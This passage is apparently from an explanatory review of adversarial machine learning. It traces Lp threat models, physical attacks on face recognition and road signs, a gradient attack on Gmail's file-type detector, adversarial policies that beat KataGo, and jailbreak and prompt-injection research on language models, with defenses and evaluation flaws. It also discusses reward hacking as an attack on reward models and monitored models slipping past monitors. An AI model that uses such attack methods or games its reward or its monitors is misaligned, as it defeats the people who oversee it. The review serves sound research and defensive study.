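min_{δ∈R} f(x + δ) ≤ min_{δ∈S} f(x + δ).

The real attacker can then also use any change in S that fools the network. Someone who uploads a picture to a social network is in this position, since they can set every pixel value and are not limited to changes of 8/255. The attacker still has to find a change that works, but can often find one using a substitute model.

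A model's vulnerability to small pixel changes doesn't show that a real attacker can fool it if the attacker can't make all of those changes. Someone walking past a camera can't set individual pixel values and doesn't know exactly which frame the camera will record, so they have no fixed starting image for which to compute a change. The model might be vulnerable to tiny pixel changes in every frame and still resist everything this person can do. The same problem arises in network intrusion detection, where the measurements a detector uses depend heavily on each other, so an attacker can't adjust each one independently, as an Lp attack would require.

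The choice of starting image also affects what a robust accuracy figure means. The MIT group's best CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on nearly half of the test images. An attacker who can choose among many photographs will pick one that works, so this figure overstates the protection against them. It can understate the protection against an attacker who must use one particular photograph, when the network withstands attacks on that one.

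In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues acknowledged that the Lp threat model can be too weak, because it excludes large changes that real attackers could make, and too strong, because it gives attackers complete control over the input. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, still defended Lp robustness as a "minimal requirement" for using models safely where security is critical. They admitted that its practical impact was unclear, since companies were deploying vulnerable models anyway and few had adopted certified defenses.

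### Glasses, road signs and a turtle

Physical attacks don't require direct control over pixels. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon made eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes how they printed a coloured pattern on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and attached it to real frames. The frames covered about 3,300 pixels, or 6.5% of a 224-by-224 face image. The researchers used gradients to choose the colours, and favoured smooth patterns that would still work if the wearer moved slightly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows a wearer whom the system identified as the actress Milla Jovovich.

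The glasses are evidence that a gradient attack can still work after it is printed and photographed, even when the wearer's head moves slightly. But the pattern was visible, and it was not small in the L∞ norm. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), Sharif and colleagues later argued that the frames were conspicuous. They and other researchers then looked for better camouflage, and *Face De-Identification* (2026) lists more natural-looking frames, patterned face masks and medical bandages.

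Another team projected patterns of light onto people's faces. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports that this worked against two open-source face recognition systems and one commercial system in tests with 50 people. All these attacks need a disguise that a bystander would accept, so they fit Gilmer and colleagues' non-suspicious category better than the Lp rules.

The best-known attack on road signs used stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Gilmer and colleagues called the altered signs "far from subtle". The changes were small only in the L0 norm, if at all, and making them took much more skill than covering the sign would have.

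In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether altered stop signs would fool a neural network viewing them from a moving vehicle. They photographed printed signs from different distances and angles, and the network recognized most of the pictures correctly. They concluded that the physical attacks of the time did not disrupt object detection from a moving vehicle. But the alterations in those attacks were optimized for one view and did not account for how a sign's appearance changes as a car approaches.

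Athalye and colleagues at MIT then showed that an attacker could account for changes in viewpoint. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimized over many simulated viewpoints, using expectation over transformation, the averaging method from the 2018 audit. An ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle a rifle from most angles. This refuted the idea that changing the viewpoint reliably protects a classifier. It did not show that a car would crash, because the researchers had full access to a single classifier, while a car can compare many frames and may have other sensors.

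Even a reliable attack is a realistic threat only if someone has a reason to use it. Carlini and colleagues noted in their guide that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it still unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems.

### Rotations and changes to the true label

In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues at MIT showed that small rotations and shifts, with no optimized pixel pattern, were enough to make ordinary image classifiers fail. Such changes rarely alter what a picture shows, but they usually far exceed the standard Lp limits on pixel changes, so an Lp test does not cover them.

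Mangal and colleagues replied that Lp methods can be adapted to rotations. A researcher can describe each rotation by its angle and limit the angle, for example to 10 degrees in either direction, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. They also cited studies in which better Lp robustness improved robustness to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues, however, had concluded from earlier evidence that the best defenses trained directly for the Lp test and did not seem to generalize to other threat models.

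No similar method exists for every change that preserves an image's meaning, because nobody can write down a general rule for when two pictures mean the same thing. Mangal and colleagues considered using a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, and any proof that relied on the second network would be unsound. This is their main reason for keeping a crude measure such as an Lp norm.

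Under this crude measure, a network can also score well by ignoring changes that matter. In 2020, Tramèr, Jacobsen and colleagues made small alterations that changed what people saw in an image while robust networks, including some with certificates, kept their original answers. Suppose someone turns a 1 into a 7 by adding a horizontal stroke of ten white pixels to the top, a change with an L2 size of about 3.2. The 2018 audit tested Defense-GAN with L2 changes of up to about 4.0, so a network perfectly robust to changes up to that size would have to classify the new digit as a 1.

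Mangal and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that any two examples with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. Whether that holds depends on the data and the budget. When Bartoldson and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget of 8/255, some of the resulting images no longer matched their labels. Greater Lp robustness is therefore an improvement only while the budget is too small to change an image's true label.

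### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. The team came from two universities and three companies, including Meta. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence by themselves, since victims may not recognize or report such attacks.

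They then obtained records from a security company that used image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, sometimes several on one page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Phishers had used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

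Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain how the attackers had made these pages. The sample also leaves out pages that the system confidently classified as harmless, because the analysts never saw them. Those would include any pages made with a very successful gradient attack. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it can't rule out more sophisticated attacks.

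Facebook's defenses against spam help explain why attackers might not bother with gradients. Facebook checks whether a program is acting automatically, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether its behaviour is unusual. A classifier examines the content only after these checks, so fooling it is not enough to get a message through. The first check can stop the rapid repeated queries that many black-box attacks need, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check led to the block.

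They also examined a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, made 320 queries and finished on the last day of the 42-day contest. The third-place entrant worked alone and made 608 queries, but had finished by day 12. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, but it was a poor measure in this contest.

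Academic researchers had paid little attention to these conditions. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five of the 88 papers tested a real system.

Gradient attacks can still be the easiest option. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found such a case in Gmail, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to help identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the network's weights, so an attacker could compute its gradients and use them to alter a malicious file so that Magika misidentified it. The file would then go to a scanner designed for another file type. This was easier than hiding malicious behaviour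 from a specialized scanner.

The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, could fool Magika on 90% of the files they tested by changing 13 bytes, while keeping each file working. With Gmail's permission, they also took steps to avoid its other filters and got a malicious PDF through the whole system to another of their own accounts. Google then deployed a new version of Magika. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. This was a test, and the researchers still knew of very few cases in which real attackers had used gradients to harm a production system.

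*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about intrusion detection. It repeats a finding by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, and adds that outsiders normally can't see a detector's gradients or query it. The paper uses this to argue against expensive defenses, but it reports no new search for attacks.

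### A threat model or a test problem?

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use the norm both as a threat model and as a test problem. A threat model is a claim about what an attacker can do, so evidence about real attackers can refute it. The test problem gives researchers a precise task for comparing networks and attacks, whether or not anyone would attack that way.

Nasr and colleagues counted changed bytes, an L0 measure, to show how easily the network failed and to compare defenses. But they wrote that a malware author has no inherent reason to change only a few. A file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as useful to the attacker if it still does its harm. Carlini co-wrote both this study and the 2019 guide, which also noted that malware needs to keep working rather than stay close to the original.

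Gilmer et al. and Apruzzese et al. want threat models based on real systems and on what an attack costs. Carlini et al. and Mangal et al. accept that the Lp norm matches real threats poorly but defend it as a minimum test. Goodfellow belongs partly to both groups. The 2018 paper by Gilmer et al. says that he, Shlens and Szegedy intended the Lp problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping its solution would generalize. In a footnote, he defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help security.

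Some papers still cite real-world threats as motivation and then study small pixel changes, without arguing that the two are connected. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists fraud detection, content filtering and medical systems as reasons for concern, and defines adversarial examples by their closeness to the original input. Its first experiment runs the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent on MNIST digits.

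## How did adversarial robustness come to count as AI safety?

Adversarial robustness came to count as AI safety mainly because a deliberate search can find failures that ordinary testing would almost never reveal. Such a search is useful even if no one would attack the system. Researchers added robustness to published safety agendas between 2016 and 2021, and a large charitable funder paid university groups to work on it. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, doubt that robustness research addresses that problem.

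### Three reasons to study robustness

In their 2019 evaluation guide, Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons for testing a system against an adversary:

- Stopping real attackers. Someone may profit from getting an advertisement past an ad blocker or hidden commands into a voice assistant.
- Estimating worst-case behaviour. The real world throws up unpredictable conditions, and designers want to know how badly the system could fail in them.
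- Comparing machines with people. An attack can expose differences that accuracy scores hide.

The evidence on whether real attackers use small pixel changes is relevant only to the first reason. The guide's example of a system that fails on one input in a billion illustrates the second. If that system handled a billion inputs a day, it would fail about once a day, but a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An even chance would take roughly 700 million tests.

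A search can do far better than guessing if the loss changes as it gets closer to a failure. Suppose the failure occurs only when 30 on-off settings all have particular values. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, so guessing is impractical. But if the loss rises a little each time one more setting is right, a searcher can flip the settings one by one, keep the flips that help, and reach the failure after at most 30 flips. If the loss stays flat until all 30 are right, the searcher can only guess.

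Carlini and colleagues concluded that if a powerful adversary can't make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that the system won't misbehave by chance. Carlini applied this to deception in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. He argued that if someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't discover how to by accident.

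The argument depends on a good search for failures, and many of the attacks that designers ran on their own defenses were weak. Even a successful attack proves only that a failure exists. The failure may be so rare that nobody would ever encounter it by chance.

To explain the guide's third reason, Carlini and colleagues named Go, chess and image classification as tasks on which machines had nearly matched or surpassed people. An attacker could still reduce some of those image classifiers to the accuracy of random guessing. They took this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, although they noted that people also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have little time to look.

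### How robustness entered the safety agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) did not include adversarial robustness among the five problems it set out for the field. The researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They supported work on security but treated it, like privacy and fairness, as a separate subject.

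They explained the five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for a tidy office by switching off its own vision, so that it sees no mess.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to decide which stray objects are rubbish, but can't ask their owners about every one.
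- Safe exploration: while trying out new mopping methods, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot takes habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Distributional shift is the problem closest to adversarial robustness, because both involve inputs unlike the system's training data. The difference is that in adversarial robustness, someone chooses the inputs to make the system fail.

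Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed robustness first among four problem areas. The others were monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this agenda and the earlier one. The later agenda was broader because it defined safety research by its emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events and did not limit it to accidents.

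Hendrycks and colleagues divided robustness into two parts. One concerned unusual events, such as the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems overreacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The other concerned adversaries, with intrusion and malware detectors as the main examples. They raised the worst-case motive as a possibility to investigate: a system trained to withstand the worst an opponent can do may also cope better with rare accidents, so the two parts might merge.

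They also wanted the field to depend less on Lp norms, and proposed studying attacks that people can see, attacks that designers did not foresee, and attackers limited to a certain number of queries. For defense, they pointed out that a self-driving car has several cameras, so comparing their images might reveal that one has been altered.

This agenda kept robustness and alignment under separate headings. It made adversarial robustness part of AI safety without claiming that a robust system would have the right goals.

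### Who paid for the university work

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT. It described the purpose as research on "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", and used the same phrase for most of its other grants to robustness researchers. The table lists 15 grants to nine universities, worth about $6.0 million in total, all made under the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

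| University | Researchers and amounts |
|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Mądry, $1,430,000 |
| Tübingen | Wieland Brendel, $590,000; Matthias Hein, $300,000 |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner, $330,000; Dawn Song, $330,000; Aditi Raghunathan, $87,829 |
| Washington | Ludwig Schmidt, $730,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan, $343,235; Zico Kolter, $330,000 |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras, $330,792; Shibani Santurkar, $330,792 |
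| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie, $265,000 and $114,000 |
| Southern California | Robin Jia, $320,000 |
| Purdue | Xiangyu Zhang, $170,000 |

Many of these researchers had already shaped adversarial robustness research. Wagner had co-designed the Carlini–Wagner attacks, Hein had co-designed AutoAttack, and Schmidt, Tsipras and Santurkar had worked with Mądry on the MIT papers.

Several of the awards date from 2021 or later, when the field's main attacks, adversarial training and testing rules were already in print. Xie received his first in January 2021 and his second, which paid for two graduate students, in January 2023, according to *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* gives August 2021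 for Jia's award. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, an entry in a database of such grants, gives the same month for Santurkar's, and Open Philanthropy gives it for Raghunathan's earlier support.

The phrase "as a means to improve AI safety" states a purpose without an argument for it. Open Philanthropy had a more specific aim for a $2,351 contract that reimbursed Steinhardt and three others for technology costs in a study of attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen. It expected the work to speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness".

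Open Philanthropy gave a fuller reason in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which invited proposals in 21 research areas and put adversarial machine learning first among five groups of topics. The funder expected to spend about $40 million in five months. In adversarial machine learning research, one team tries to make a system follow a safety rule very reliably, and another looks for cases in which it breaks the rule. Open Philanthropy considered such testing necessary to ensure that a system has a low probability of catastrophic failure. By then, its focus had moved from image classifiers to language models.

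### Attacks on game-playing systems

Systems that choose actions can also be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, including some that play far better than any person. Adam Gleave and colleagues at Berkeley showed this for simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They took networks that other researchers had trained to play two-player physical games and trained a new opponent against each one by trial and error. The opponent could influence its victim's inputs only by moving its own body.

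In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one, without ever standing up. It collapsed into odd positions on the ground, and the runner stumbled. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every game against this adversary, though it did worse against ordinary blockers. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, without getting in its way.

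These robots were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed their vulnerability. Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that idea in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their first successful adversary got KataGo to end the game too early under a scoring rule used for computer play, and Go players objected that this was a technicality. A later adversary, which did not depend on the rule, got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring without KataGo detecting the threat.

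This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned its method and beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against that version and two other defenses:

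- Against KataGo trained on the added positions, the new adversary won 91% of games.
- Against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, it won 81%.
- Against a program built on a different type of network, it won 78%.

Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. Go should have favoured defenders, since its rules are exact and a program can practise against itself almost without limit. But the attackers could play a fixed program as often as they liked, and it learned nothing from its defeats, whereas a human professional would probably not fall for the same trick for long. Even so, the results count heavily against the hope that high average skill brings robustness. The attacks consisted of legal moves, so they also needed no limit on how much an input could be changed.

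### Does robustness help with alignment?

Many alignment researchers distinguish a model that an outsider misuses from a model that pursues the wrong goal by itself. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, the harmful intention is the user's. But a model that deceives its supervisors to reach its own ends can do so without any outsider's involvement. Robustness to outsiders wouldn't correct that model's goal, and might only make it pursue the goal more reliably.

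Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, also prioritized "safety", which concerns violations that nobody is trying to cause, over "security". It asked for cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal and excluded mere confusion or error, because Open Philanthropy expected those failures to disappear as models became more capable.

That expectation leads to a second doubt, that robustness research may mainly improve products. Companies already want reliable malware detectors and chatbots that don't embarrass them. If they would fix weaknesses in these products anyway, a charity that pays for the same work adds little to safety.

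Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that companies might not do enough, because they have an incentive to make systems partly robust but much less incentive to prepare for rare events outside their experience, and competition pushes them to take shortcuts. The Go results are also evidence against the idea that systems stop making incompetent errors as they become more capable. KataGo made such an error despite playing at a superhuman level, and direct attempts to fix the problem did not eliminate it. We don't yet know whether more general systems will behave the same way.

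Defenders of robustness research also argue that it matters when there is no outside attacker. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgments to score the first one's answers. Training searches for answers that score well, so if the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, the search will tend to find them, much as PGD finds images that a classifier gets wrong. In this case, reward hacking, a problem from the 2016 list, amounts to an adversarial attack on the reward model.

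Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the highest possible score. If the system generates 10 answers and keeps the one with the best score, it will choose one of these answers about 0.1% of the time. If it generates 10,000, it will do so about 63% of the time, even though the reward model is just as accurate on average.

Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI observed this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized a language model against a smaller reward model, the score from the smaller one kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

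The reply is a good argument for robust judges, but a weaker one for the standard image tests. A model in training can produce any answer, so a judge that withstood only small changes to a given answer would offer little protection.

A similar problem arises after training, when developers use one model to monitor another. Open Philanthropy warned against relying too much on monitors, since they have their own defects and the monitored model might find ways around them. A monitor doesn't have to be perfect, however, because a harmful plan with several steps gives it several chances to detect the plan. The extra chances help little if the model has found one method that reliably fools the monitor at every step, much as shared weaknesses undermined the combined detectors in the Berkeley tests.

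In his talk, Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. His own field had made very limited progress on recognizing a slightly altered picture of a cat, a task any five-year-old can do. A plan that needs a learned judge to withstand unlimited optimization would not meet this criterion, but a plan that limits how hard the system can search, or what it can do if it fools the judge, might.

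## What changed when the target became a language model?

When researchers turned from image classifiers to language models, they lost the fixed limits on perturbations, correct labels and useful gradients that had made robustness measurable. A language model accepts text of almost any length and writes an answer, and someone has to decide whether that answer is harmful.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's intent.

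| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values, which can change by tiny amounts | Tokens, which an attacker can only swap whole |
| Limit on the attacker | A distance, such as 8/255 per pixel value | None, apart from the length of text the model accepts |
| Successful attack | A wrong label | A harmful answer, according to some judge |
| Target | Usually one network with public weights | Often a system with filters and tools, whose weights are secret |

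Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why the distance limit did not carry over to language models. Image researchers needed altered pictures to stay close to the original, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog also changes the correct label and so isn't an interesting attack. A developer who never wants a model to explain bomb-making wants it to refuse whatever the prompt looks like, so an attacker's prompt doesn't have to stay close to any original.

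### Earlier attacks on text

Attacks on text systems go back to the spam studies of 2004 and 2005. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang at Stanford tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph. They added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. If the question was which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the new sentence might say that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

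People's scores fell too, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but the attack used the worst of up to five sentences, which gave people several chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, they scored 89.2%. Jia and Liang saw the weakness as the opposite of the one in image classifiers, which change their answers when nothing important has changed. These systems did not account for an important change in the name and date.

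At the University of Oregon, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, adapted gradients to text. Their team included Daniel Lowd, co-author of the 2005 spam study. A classifier can represent each character as a list of zeros with a single one marking the letter. Replacing letter a with letter b moves the one to a different place, so

estimated rise in loss = (slope for b) − (slope for a).

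If the slopes are 0.9 and 0.2, the estimated rise is 0.7. A single gradient computation ranks every possible swap. The ranking is approximate because slopes describe the effect of tiny changes, and a swap is a much larger change.

An attack that could change up to 10% of the characters in a news article made a topic classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of articles. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% in a test with no confidence requirement, and it slightly improved accuracy on clean text. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the remaining failures mainly to the familiar problem of training against a weaker attack than the one used in testing. Swapping whole words was much harder, and under rules meant to preserve the meaning, they could create adversarial versions of only 2% of the film reviews that a classifier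 had labelled correctly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found short token sequences that could trigger a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. One reduced a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% at recognizing when one sentence follows from another. Another made GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text in unrelated contexts. The sequences also worked on other models for every task the team considered.

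### A test with known solutions

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues from Google DeepMind and three universities asked whether models trained to be harmless stay harmless when someone searches for the worst possible input. They let an attacker add up to 30 tokens to a harmless conversation, and counted the attack as successful if the model then produced a chosen piece of toxic text. With the tokens in the more effective of two positions, the stronger of two existing attacks succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some.

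The attacks failed against Vicuna either because it was robust or because they were too weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built problems with known solutions, an approach that Zimmermann and colleagues had used on image defenses. They tried up to a million short token sequences on GPT-2 until one produced a rare continuation, then checked whether the attacks could find any sequence with the same effect. The stronger attack solved 11.1% of the problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

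They next attacked models that accept images as well as text, running PGD on the pixels. The attack succeeded every time on all four versions they tested. Although they set no real limit on the size of the change, the average L2 distance was only 0.86 to 3.91. Some of these models were built on Vicuna, whose safety training had withstood the text attacks but did not withstand the image attack.

PGD searches for an adversarial image by adjusting pixels gradually and measuring the effect, but text is harder to search this way because there are no intermediate values between tokens. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed. Their results with images could not prove this, because an image may put the model into a state that no text can produce. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues, in a study led from Carnegie Mellon, automated the search for jailbreaks and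 found that some also worked on other models.

### What image defenses lost in translation

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues at the University of Maryland and New York University tried the main kinds of image defense against Zou's attack. They had the most trouble with adversarial training. The MIT group had needed seven gradient steps to attack a training image, but finding a single attack string for a language model could take hours on several processors, so it was impractical to create new ones throughout training.

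Jain and colleagues instead trained a model to refuse harmful requests that people had written. The automated attack still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time, about the same as before. The training didn't include the optimized attacks, so this result doesn't show that true adversarial training would fail. Other researchers alter a model's internal values during training. This makes gradients useful again, but the altered values no longer correspond to anything a user can type. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) is a recent attempt to make adversarial training work on text.

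Input filtering did better. Automated attacks tend to produce gibberish, which a language model finds improbable. The filter computes

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the score is 2.3, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. The filter rejects prompts that score above a threshold. It caught at least 99% of the attack prompts on each of five models, but a version that checked the text in short stretches also rejected about 9% of harmless prompts.

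When Jain and colleagues made the attack favour probable text as well, it lost much of its strength, whereas attackers had easily met two goals at once on images. The most successful variant still got past the filter for improbable text 32% of the time. The filter also doesn't protect against fluent jailbreaks written by people. The researchers had set its threshold high enough to let plainly worded harmful requests through.

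Rewriting the prompt with a second model is the text version of cleaning an image. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack, but it also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. An attacker who knew the rewriting model could make it reproduce the attack string exactly. A milder method, splitting tokens into smaller pieces, reduced the success rate only to 52%. It also made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests when there was no attack.

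Randomized smoothing lost its guarantee when it was applied to language models. Some defenses still alter the prompt at random, but the proof for images only covers changes within a certain distance of the input, and a jailbreak may lie at any distance. Rando and colleagues concluded that no current defense for language models has formally quantifiable security.

Jain and colleagues proposed limiting attackers by how much computation they use instead of how far they change the input, and treating white-box robustness as only an aspiration. Attackers who have a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also takes the attacker's computing power into account. A computation limit suits automated searches better than jailbreaks that a person writes in a few minutes. The favourable results for filtering and rewriting depended on text searches that Carlini and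 colleagues had shown to miss known solutions, so these defences needed testing against attackers who adapt.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In 2025 Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and a colleague, at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, argued that the problems had become harder in three ways. They warned that another decade of work might produce little real progress.

Adversarial robustness is harder to define for language models because "harmful" has no formal meaning and researchers have not agreed on which attacks count. A model may repeat a harmful sentence when a user asks it to, but that reveals no new weakness. Under some threat models, the attacker can even retrain the network. This would make the attacker's task trivial in an image test, since anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong.

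Attacks on language models are harder to find automatically because automated searches over text are close to random guessing, and people still find better attacks by hand. The MIT group ran PGD inside its training loop, but a designer can't do the same with a skilled person. Designers therefore mostly train defenses against attacks that someone has already found.

Evaluation is harder because researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers. Some judges count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. An attack may fool the judge along with the model. A defense could also use the same judge to block every answer it flags, and so get a perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an earlier test.

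Rando and colleagues considered several objections. One was that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a classifier must still label pictures of guacamole as "guacamole", while a language model never needs to give instructions for explosives. They replied that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another objection was that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accepted that this may be true of typical attacks, but saw little improvement against the worst ones.

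Defenders can also use a second model to check a language model's answer before the user sees it. Image classifiers offered no such opportunity because they output only a label. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) shared most of the ETH team's concerns but acknowledged strong experimental results for such filters.

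### Small datasets and unreliable judges

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and Mila in Montreal measured some of these problems. They found that common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that some papers used as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. For the same success rate on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the interval would extend only about one percentage point either way.

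Small choices in the code also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one Llama model under several reasonable settings, and its success rate varied from 71% to 85%. In another test, mishandling an invisible space character lowered the rate by 28%. They also compared two popular judges on 5.27 million answers and found that their estimates of the attack success rate differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

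A judge's mistakes add up when the attacker can try repeatedly. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Beyer and colleagues recommended reporting attacks that get multiple tries separately from those that get one, and having a person check about 100 answers for every new attack or defense. They conceded that small datasets take fewer resources to use and can reveal large effects, and that other areas of machine learning have advanced despite poor measurements.

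### Simpler objectives, and the evidence from 2026

Schwinn and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the Beyer paper, proposed studying smaller problems. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which a word list can detect. They could also train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input, so that a successful attack is certain to exist, as in the known-solution tests of 2023.

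The obvious risk is that these small problems become another toy game, as Gilmer and colleagues had called the Lp problem. Schwinn and colleagues admitted that people had defeated most leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed. They offered the small problems to complement realistic tests. Rando and colleagues likewise wanted researchers to state whether they are studying a real security risk or a well-defined scientific problem, and wanted their work judged accordingly.

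Work in 2026 has documented the measurement problems more fully but has not solved them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models with public weights. Attacks in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when scored by keyword matching, but 2.7% when scored by a language model. The ranking of two other attacks reversed when the team changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

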